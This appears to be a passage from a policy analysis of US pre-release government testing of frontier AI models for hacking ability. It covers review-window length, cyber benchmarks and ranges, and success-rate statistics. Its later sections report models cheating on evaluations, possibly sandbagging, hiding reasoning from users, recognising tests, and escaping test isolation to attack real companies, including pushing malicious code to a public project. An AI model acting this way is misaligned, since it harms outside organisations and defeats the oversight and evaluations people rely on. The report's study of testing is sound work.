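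The preview began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company restricted access at the government's request and told the government which partners were participating. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government approved each by name. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, drawing on The Information, also describes case-by-case approval. OpenAI's wording is milder, but the later court index refers to "cleared" partners, which supports the press accounts.

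Partners used the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, with safeguards on. One safeguard pauses the model in risky cases while a second, larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. OpenAI wanted to learn whether these safeguards also blocked legitimate security work, which is hard to test without real users.

Meanwhile CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. OpenAI announced the general release late on July 7 and launched the model on July 9. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that he did not describe them. The changes could have been important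 fixes to the safeguards or minor adjustments. Altman thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next one to go more smoothly. A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission for the release, saying "no such permission is required or granted".

The 13 days from June 26 to July 9 correspond better to the stage after the review window, between partner release and general release, for which the order sets no time limit. They are sometimes taken as a trial run of the window itself, but the part that resembles it came before June 26, when officials were previewing the model. The length of that preview is not public. The testers were different too, since the published accounts name CAISI, which has no guaranteed role under the order, and do not mention the NSA. The episode is good evidence of how officials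 and a developer handle partners and late changes, but weak evidence of what the NSA can do with a model in 30 days.

### Whether 30 days is the right length

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who credited David Sacks with getting the review period cut to 30 days. WIRED reported that Sacks and AI companies had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the change as a likely compromise between officials worried about security and those sympathetic to industry. None of these accounts gives a technical reason for 30 days.

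If a model were due for release to partners on October 1, the 90-day period in the May draft would start on July 3. The order's 30-day period would start on September 1, and the 14-day period that some in industry wanted would start on September 17.

More computing power can shorten automated testing. OpenAI's automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip. About 2,100 such chips could do that work in 14 days, 970 in 30 days or 320 in 90. Human work is harder to speed up. Testers need a few days to get a model running with their tools, and experts need time to learn how to get the best out of it. A plausible 30-day plan would allow a week for set-up and automated tests, two weeks for expert work, and a final week for the developer to fix problems and the testers to check the fixes. If they had only 14 days, they would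 probably cut that final stage first. The Congressional Research Service's list of possible gaps in the scheme includes a review too short to identify risks. That danger would be greatest for a model that works in unfamiliar ways.

Patching takes longer. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so the original draft would have matched ordinary practice. Attackers often move faster. The security company Mandiant found that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If a model finds thousands of flaws, even 90 days would not be enough to fix them all, and some operators take months to install an available patch.

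But patching can continue after the review window closes. In the October example, maintainers have 42 days before general release to patch a flaw that officials find and report on September 10, and 17 days for one that a partner finds on October 5. Partners know their own systems and can together search far more code than a government team can. An extra month of partner access would therefore probably get more flaws patched than an extra month of government access. The order limits the government's stage but leaves the partners' stage open, so developers and officials have to negotiate the more important period for defence case by case.

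Delay harms security as well as business. OpenAI objected that restricted access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and a hospital outside the partner group cannot use the model to check its own systems while it waits. Waiting also has a commercial cost because competitors keep releasing models. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. That cost is higher if officials insist on near-final versions, because the developer then has a nearly finished product that it cannot sell. Government testing could, however, overlap with the developer's own pre-launch tests. OpenAI, for example, spent several weeks attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards. With that overlap, 30 days might add only a week or two to the schedule, while 90 days would almost certainly hold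 up the launch.

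## How cyber capability is tested

In August 2026, The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* quoted a White House official as saying that the programme would check whether a model can identify vulnerabilities, penetrate external networks or do other things that attackers could misuse. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* gave a similar list that month but did not attribute it to anyone.

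The Reuters report of August 3, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026), is vaguer. It says only that the tests would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models, and that the official gave no details of the tests or the metrics. Rozen's later version, *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026), added that the official had not said whether any of it would become public. Neither version mentions external networks, so that detail comes from a single secondary report. The detail is still plausible, because nearly every public test of hacking ability involves finding flaws or breaking into networks. OpenAI probably knows more, since Sam Altman had discussed the details of the tests at the White House the week before, according to Rozen.

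The government's own tests are classified, so public tests are the nearest guide to its methods. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test in which UK AISI and CAISI, a US agency, had the Chinese model develop exploits and attack a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 did significantly worse than the latest frontier models on both tasks. CAISI's participation shows that at least one US agency already uses methods familiar from public research.

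Public tests range from short puzzles to simulated attacks on whole networks. The more realistic ones cost more to build and run, so testers usually combine several kinds.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed program or machine. They give the model ordinary security tools and access to the target. The model succeeds if it exploits the flaw and returns the flag, which a computer can check instantly. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, usually averaged over several attempts at each.

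The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

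In AISI's subsequent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, that model scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch. The top two scores are too close to rank those models. Mythos Preview's score probably differs from its earlier one because the sets of tasks differed.

AISI also used narrow tasks to compare open-weight models with closed ones. According to The Decoder, it found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The lag was four to five months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. This comparison measures hacking specifically, so it is more useful than a general estimate of the lag for judging the exemption for open models. AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the later jumps by Mythos Preview and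 GPT-5.5.

A high puzzle score shows that a model has the individual skills of an attacker. It is weaker evidence that the model could use them on a real target, because the puzzle's author has guaranteed that an exploitable flaw exists. The model also doesn't have to choose among hundreds of machines, most of which would be no use in an attack.

### Finding flaws in real software

Real programs can have millions of lines of code, and no one has planted clues in them. In the easier version of this test, testers give the model an old copy of a program, often with a short description of a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed. The model has to write an input that triggers the flaw. Testers can check the input by running it on both the old and the patched program to see whether only the old one crashes. The score is the share of known flaws that the model reproduces.

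In the harder version, testers give the model current software and no description. The model succeeds if it finds a flaw the maintainers do not know about, and human experts may have to confirm that the flaw is real and new. Failure is hard to interpret because the software may not contain a flaw of the required kind, so a score of 40% could be close to the best possible result or far below it.

FrontierCyber is a set of 226 challenges from the security testing company Irregular that use current software and hardware. Testers give the model a security objective they can verify, without planting a flaw or preparing a route to it. Some challenges can be solved with a known vulnerability, but others require a new one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found several zero-days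 during the challenges, including one in a widely used open-source database and one on an up-to-date mobile device.

Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions did not match the models' results well. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Tasks that experts consider hard are not necessarily hard for a model, which is a problem for any threshold that depends on experts' labels, such as "can solve hard tasks".

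### Writing a working exploit

Crashing a program is often only a nuisance. An attacker usually wants to run commands on the machine or read its data, and modern systems have several layers of protection against this. In an exploit test, the model gets a known vulnerability and must use it to produce a particular effect, which testers verify on an isolated machine. The score is the share of vulnerabilities the model turned into working exploits.

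This ability matters most after a patch is released but before operators install it. Anyone can learn from the patch where the flaw was, so a model that writes exploits quickly shortens the time operators have to update.

The meaning of a test result depends on exactly how the test defines success. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular found that Astra could exploit a flaw in a common browser to run its own code. But the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines misbehaving code. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

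Public benchmark scores can also be hard to interpret because a model may have seen the flaws or their exploits during training, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Because OpenAI was concerned about contamination, it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. It also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark.

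Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the recent flaws could also be harder. The sample was also small enough that a different 20 flaws of similar difficulty could easily have raised or lowered the score by ten points. The new set is still the better guide to what an attacker could do with next month's patches. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI says it is reporting the zero-days to the maintainers.

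### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine these skills. The model usually starts with access to one machine in a simulated network and a goal, such as taking control of the whole network. It has to explore, find passwords or flaws, move to other machines and keep track of what it has learned. Testers count full completions and record how many steps the model finished, to distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

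AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, four sections and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the range in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could account for some of the improvement on the first range. But the result supports the framework's reported preference for near-final models, since testing only an early version could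 have led officials to underestimate the finished model.

Both ranges were small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately built a route through them. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers of its newest range, Zero Energy, modelled likely threats and reviewed the network's security as a company might, but planted no route. To succeed, a model has to find a weakness they did not intend to leave.

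AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both Astra models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI has published results on this range only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other laboratories' models.

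Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still strong evidence of a large improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against well-run corporate networks.

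### AgentCyberRange

AISI does not open its ranges to the public, so other researchers cannot rerun them. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open alternative from Fudan University in China. It has two parts, one for getting into a network from the internet and one for spreading through it.

The first part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, including the blogging software WordPress. Eighteen were zero-days, 56 were publicly known, and the researchers added the other 36. The model starts with only the application's web address. It gets credit if it exploits a flaw on the benchmark's list and causes a real effect, such as reading random text that the testers placed in the database.

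The second part consists of eight imitation company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 belong to the intended routes and 113 are decoys. Some networks have antivirus software. In others, a second AI agent defends the network and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. The model proves that it controls a machine by leaving a marker file there, and proves that it has full control by leaving one in a protected folder.

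Liu and colleagues gave six models the same tools and instructions. Each model could take up to 150 actions on a web application or 500 on a network, with a two-hour limit for either. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 16.1% on the web applications and 31.7% on the networks. Claude Opus 4.7 came second in both, with 14.5% and 15.0%. It refused to attack in 12 of the network trials on safety grounds, and the researchers left those trials out of its score. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but a customer using the ordinary product would have met the refusals.

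GPT-5.5 found 35% of the web flaws that lay two interactions from the front page but only 11% of those six away. In the networks, models spent much of their time on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one failed case, they took over a company's internal wiki but missed the route to the next machine because they did not search the wiki properly for passwords. They also set off honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to reveal intruders. But when antivirus software deleted their tools, models could alter the tools and quickly regain access.

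These scores are hard to compare with Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy, though they look much lower. All six models are older than GPT-5.6 and the Astra models. AgentCyberRange also has a two-hour time limit. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so every successful run there would have counted as a failure under that limit.

### What a success rate means

The same model can get very different scores depending on how many attempts testers allow. If it has probability p of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

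If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing all ten attempts is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65%. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task, if one measures success per attempt and the other measures at least one success in ten attempts.

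Long attacks have the opposite effect, because every step has to work. The figures below, which are also illustrative, give the chance of completing a whole attack if every step is equally likely to succeed and the model cannot retry a failed step.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 72% |

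Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step attack from 36% to 82%, though the same improvement looks minor on a test of single skills. This is one reason why a model can seem to improve gradually on puzzles and suddenly on ranges. Mythos Preview went from completing the 32-step range in three of ten attempts to six of ten. If all the steps were equally hard, a rise in the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would produce that change.

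In real attacks, however, models retry failed steps, and they tend to get stuck at one or two hard points instead of failing at random. The table helps explain why reliability matters, but testers could not use it to predict a range score from a puzzle score.

The AgentCyberRange results show how much the first formula can overestimate success when applied to an average. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1% of the web tasks per attempt on average. If every task had that same probability, three attempts would have solved about 41% of them, but the actual figure was 28.2%. On the networks, the formula gives 68%, compared with an actual 43.9%. The estimates are too high because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and repeating an attempt adds little in either case. An evaluator who ran each task once and used the formula to estimate the effect of repeated attempts would overstate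 the danger.

Whether an attack should be judged by its success rate over one attempt or several depends on the target. The attack in the earlier example, which succeeds 36% of the time, has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and on an unmonitored range the only expense is computing. On a network with an alert security team, the first failure may lead the defenders to shut the attacker out, so the single-attempt rate is the better guide.

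Small samples add uncertainty too. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in all 12 of 12 runs about one time in 15.

Testers also have to decide how much computing to allow, and they usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI uses 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks trends on its narrow tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges. It found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100 million limit. A published score therefore reflects a particular token budget, and an attacker who can pay for more tokens might get better results.

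### Which tests are already too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

The original ExploitBench is saturated, at least for GPT-6 Astra, and so are parts of Atomic Challenges, Irregular's suite of short, well-defined tasks. The table combines Irregular's results with AISI's.

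| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber: medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber: hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy: completed runs | 0% | 100% |

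The first two rows show only a modest improvement. The longer and more realistic tests show a much larger one, because GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on them were well below the maximum. The main exception is evasion, where Astra made no progress.

AISI's attempt to measure the trend ran into the same problem. The institute estimates how long each narrow task would take a human expert and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for the best models was doubling every eight months. It revised that to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the faster rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about an hour and a half in a year.

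Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond this trend. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. If a model never fails the longest tasks, testers can't tell how long a task must be before it starts failing. AISI keeps the token limit low partly so that models still fail sometimes, because without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The rate of progress in 2026 is uncertain, mostly because the tests were too short to measure it.

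Zero Energy was meant to be harder, but its pass rate already has no room to rise for the two Astra models. Time and cost per run can still distinguish models that both succeed. FrontierCyber, ExploitGym and the recent version of ExploitBench still had room for higher scores when OpenAI and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra. AgentCyberRange is harder to judge because its published scores come from older models.

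The government's benchmark can still serve as a threshold for coverage once it is saturated, meaning that all the newest models pass it. But officials could not use it to tell which of two covered models needs more attention, or how much more dangerous this year's models are than last year's. Because the tasks are secret, developers cannot train a model on them, even by accident, so the tasks should stay useful for longer than public ones. New tasks will still be necessary as models improve.

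### From scores to a judgement of risk

A score alone does not show how much harm a model could do. That depends on who could use the model, how much an attack would cost, how fast it would be and what kind of target it would work against.

AgentCyberRange gives some evidence about how much skill a user needs. Besides the basic test, Liu and colleagues ran versions that told the model where the weak points were and then what kind of flaw to look for. More concrete hints raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% on networks. A skilled attacker who can supply such hints would therefore get much more from the model than a beginner. Officials should worry more about a model that does well without hints, because far more people could use it.

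Cost depends on reliability as well as on the price of computing. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in ten, an attacker pays $500 on average for each success, but only about $50 if the attempt nearly always succeeds. That lower figure is close to the estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy, and far less than a human expert would charge for several days of work. At that price, attackers could afford to target small organisations that were never worth an expert's time. Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber were substantially cheaper than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models cost the same per token.

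Speed matters because defenders need time to react. An attack that takes five hours can start after staff go home and finish before they return. A model can also attack many networks at once, which a human team cannot do.

The largest uncertainty in the public results is whether models can attack defended targets. AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, but nobody was monitoring it. AgentCyberRange includes some simulated defenders, and the models it tested were easy to detect. GPT-6 Astra's score of 52% for evading detection suggests that this weakness may persist in newer models, though a specialised attacker might compensate for it.

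Many organisations have no security team on duty at night, so results from undefended ranges are still relevant to them. In response to the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised AISI on its harder ranges, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer turns this kind of evidence into a decision. The company's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected, important systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general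 goal.

OpenAI could not determine from a single score whether a model meets that definition, so it combined public and private benchmarks with tests led by human experts. In those tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from ordinary user access to full control. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level and that it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen the safeguards.

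Irregular tested the same model and reached a more cautious conclusion. It agreed that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but wrote that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". The expert-led tests may also have given the model more time or better direction than Irregular's standard set-up. If the experts helped much, those tests are weaker evidence for the "without human intervention" part of the definition. OpenAI's decision was reasonable as a precaution, since a successful attack proves that a capability exists even if other testers' attacks fail. But competent testers can still disagree about whether the same model meets a definition, especially one that depends on a word such as "hardened".

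Safeguards are a separate part of the risk. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy to measure what the models can do, because the public versions would refuse much of that work. OpenAI tested its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in these tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, and if each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight prompts would give a roughly even chance of at least one success. But OpenAI also uses external filters and monitors accounts across conversations, so repeated attempts are more likely to get a user noticed.

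Good safeguards could justify a wider or faster release, but they would probably not take a model out of the framework, because coverage depends on capability alone.

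## Where the tests can fail

Because coverage depends only on capability, a test that understates a model's ability could let the model reach the public without review. A test can also measure a different version from the one people later use. In the summer of 2026, several testers discovered that their cyber tests had reached real companies.

### Missed capability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools, unclear instructions, too little computing time or too few attempts.

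Testers can miss a capability if they make too few attempts. Suppose a model fails a task in all ten attempts. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. By a common convention, testers rule out a value of p only if it would make ten failures less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^10 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so the model could have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

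| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Low success rates matter because attackers can try many targets. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, so the testers would probably record a zero. An attacker who used it once against each of 100 similar networks would break into five of them on average. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts. The fastest Zero Energy run cost an estimated $50, and at that price 300 attempts would cost $15,000, which is trivial for a government.

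Running a test more times does not help if every run is too short. No model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones", its 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped each run at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded no completions, however many runs they made.

In March, AISI and Irregular warned in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* measured the effect. For about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks, models succeeded only with at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A tight limit affects long tasks most, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a human expert would take. Newer models also gain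 more from a larger budget, so a test with a fixed limit increasingly understates what they can do.

AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and report how the score changes, ideally raising the budget until the score stops rising. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly holds that a plain score is adequate if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. A model could fall below the government's classified threshold with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million, so the threshold means little unless the agencies also set the token budget.

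Scores can also be too high, because models cheat. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that obtained correct answers by cheating on a benchmark. OpenAI's scoring program did not check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so it would have counted those answers as successes. Testers can catch much of this cheating by reading the record of what the model did, though AISI warns that its automated checks may miss some cases.

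### The model tested and the model used

Developers keep training a model after testers first see it, which is the main reason to prefer near-final versions. Shah (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI published its results for the improved Mythos Preview only a month after the model's launch. The review window is also a month long, so a test of an early version on the first day may be out of date by the last.

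A model can also become more capable after release, sometimes without further training. In 2024 AISI listed developments that should prompt a new test, including major updates, connections to web search or other software, fine-tuning for a particular field, and better agent frameworks from other companies. Computing also gets cheaper, so attackers can eventually afford an amount that only a well-funded tester could pay for at launch.

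Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards, so their results can also differ from how the model behaves in normal use. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes this point about the joint British and American test that compared Kimi K3 with American models running without their usual safeguards. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

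A model that seemed safe enough at launch because of its safeguards may no longer seem so once someone publishes a way around them. Raconteur reported that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models, and that every model was vulnerable. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

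The review window closes before partners receive the model, so tests run during it cannot detect later changes. Section 3(a) would let the agencies rerun their benchmark after a major update, a new tool or a serious jailbreak, but they would again need the developer to switch off the safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it sabotages its work when it has the chance. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could behave well in such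 a test but differently after release.

The 96% figure is a weaker reason to doubt cyber scores. A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested has not necessarily accepted it or changed its behaviour. The instructions for cyber tests also usually present the task openly as an exercise. And knowing about the test does not give a model skills it lacks, so a model that writes a working exploit without cheating does have that ability.

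Low scores are more open to doubt because a model could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 did this. In OpenAI's July tests, awareness of being graded had the opposite effect. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking real systems because they wrongly thought the scoring program would also require proof of how they got it.

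The figure matters more for tests of safeguards and conduct than for tests of hacking ability. A model that detects signs of a test may refuse a harmful request that it would carry out for a customer. Officials should therefore trust evidence that a covered model can hack more than evidence that it behaves well.

Testers look for both problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In April, AISI studied cases in which Mythos Preview was already sabotaging a task and continued. In 65% of them, its reasoning did not match what it presented to the user, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. Testers who saw only the final output would have missed the mismatch. But this method may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models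 are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

With access to the weights, testers can also retrain the model on a few correct solutions and see whether its score rises sharply, which would suggest that it had been holding back. An ordinary interface may allow neither method, so how far officials can trust a low score depends on the form of access developers agree to.

### Tests that reached real systems

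A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Between July and September 2026, several developers and AISI disclosed that models had acted against outsiders during cyber evaluations. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), the incidents at Meta and Anthropic began with configuration errors, while at OpenAI an agent exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. AISI, by contrast, had provided internet access on purpose.

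| Whose test | Internet access intended? | How models reached outside systems | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | They broke through the isolation | Intrusions into Hugging Face and OpenAI's research systems |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No | A configuration error left a connection open | Unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | No | A configuration error left a connection open | One real website compromised |
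| Meta | No | A configuration error left a connection open | One company hacked |
| AISI | Yes | They used permitted access for actions outside the task | 19 unauthorised actions, with no known real-world harm |

The OpenAI incident is the clearest case of models leaving their intended limits. It happened while the company was testing several models with reduced safeguards. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to communicate, shared what they had learned and got out through previously unknown flaws. Some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. One OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the company did not begin stopping the tests until July 19. It had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning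 to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the review window would not have applied to it. Woodward and Rogoyski think current regulation focuses on the terms of public release and neglects how companies deploy and contain their models.

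Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents after a review of 141,006 runs. They began with an ordinary mistake, in which Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access while the test environment, built by Irregular, was connected. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. It later found a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar error in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, where a fictional target had the same name as a real website.

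Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently taken the real internet for a simulation, but it has since revised that view. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

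A configuration error therefore explains how these models reached real systems, but only part of what they did there. Three incidents involving Google's models support this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2026), those models also got into real companies' systems, but stopped after determining that the companies were real. Google had known about the incidents since July but disclosed them only when the newspaper asked.

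Less is public about Meta's case. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model hacked an organisation that Meta did not name, and that the company promised a full retrospective. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its ability to detect problems as they happened and its process for approving tests with reduced safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how a deliberately permissive test went wrong. The institute ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, and ten of the runs produced the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent used its fake GitHub identities to press for approval of malicious code it had submitted to a public software project. A human maintainer refused it. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to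 use it only for that. Faulty instructions also made some tasks look impossible to complete within the exercise, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. No agent tried to break out of the test environment.

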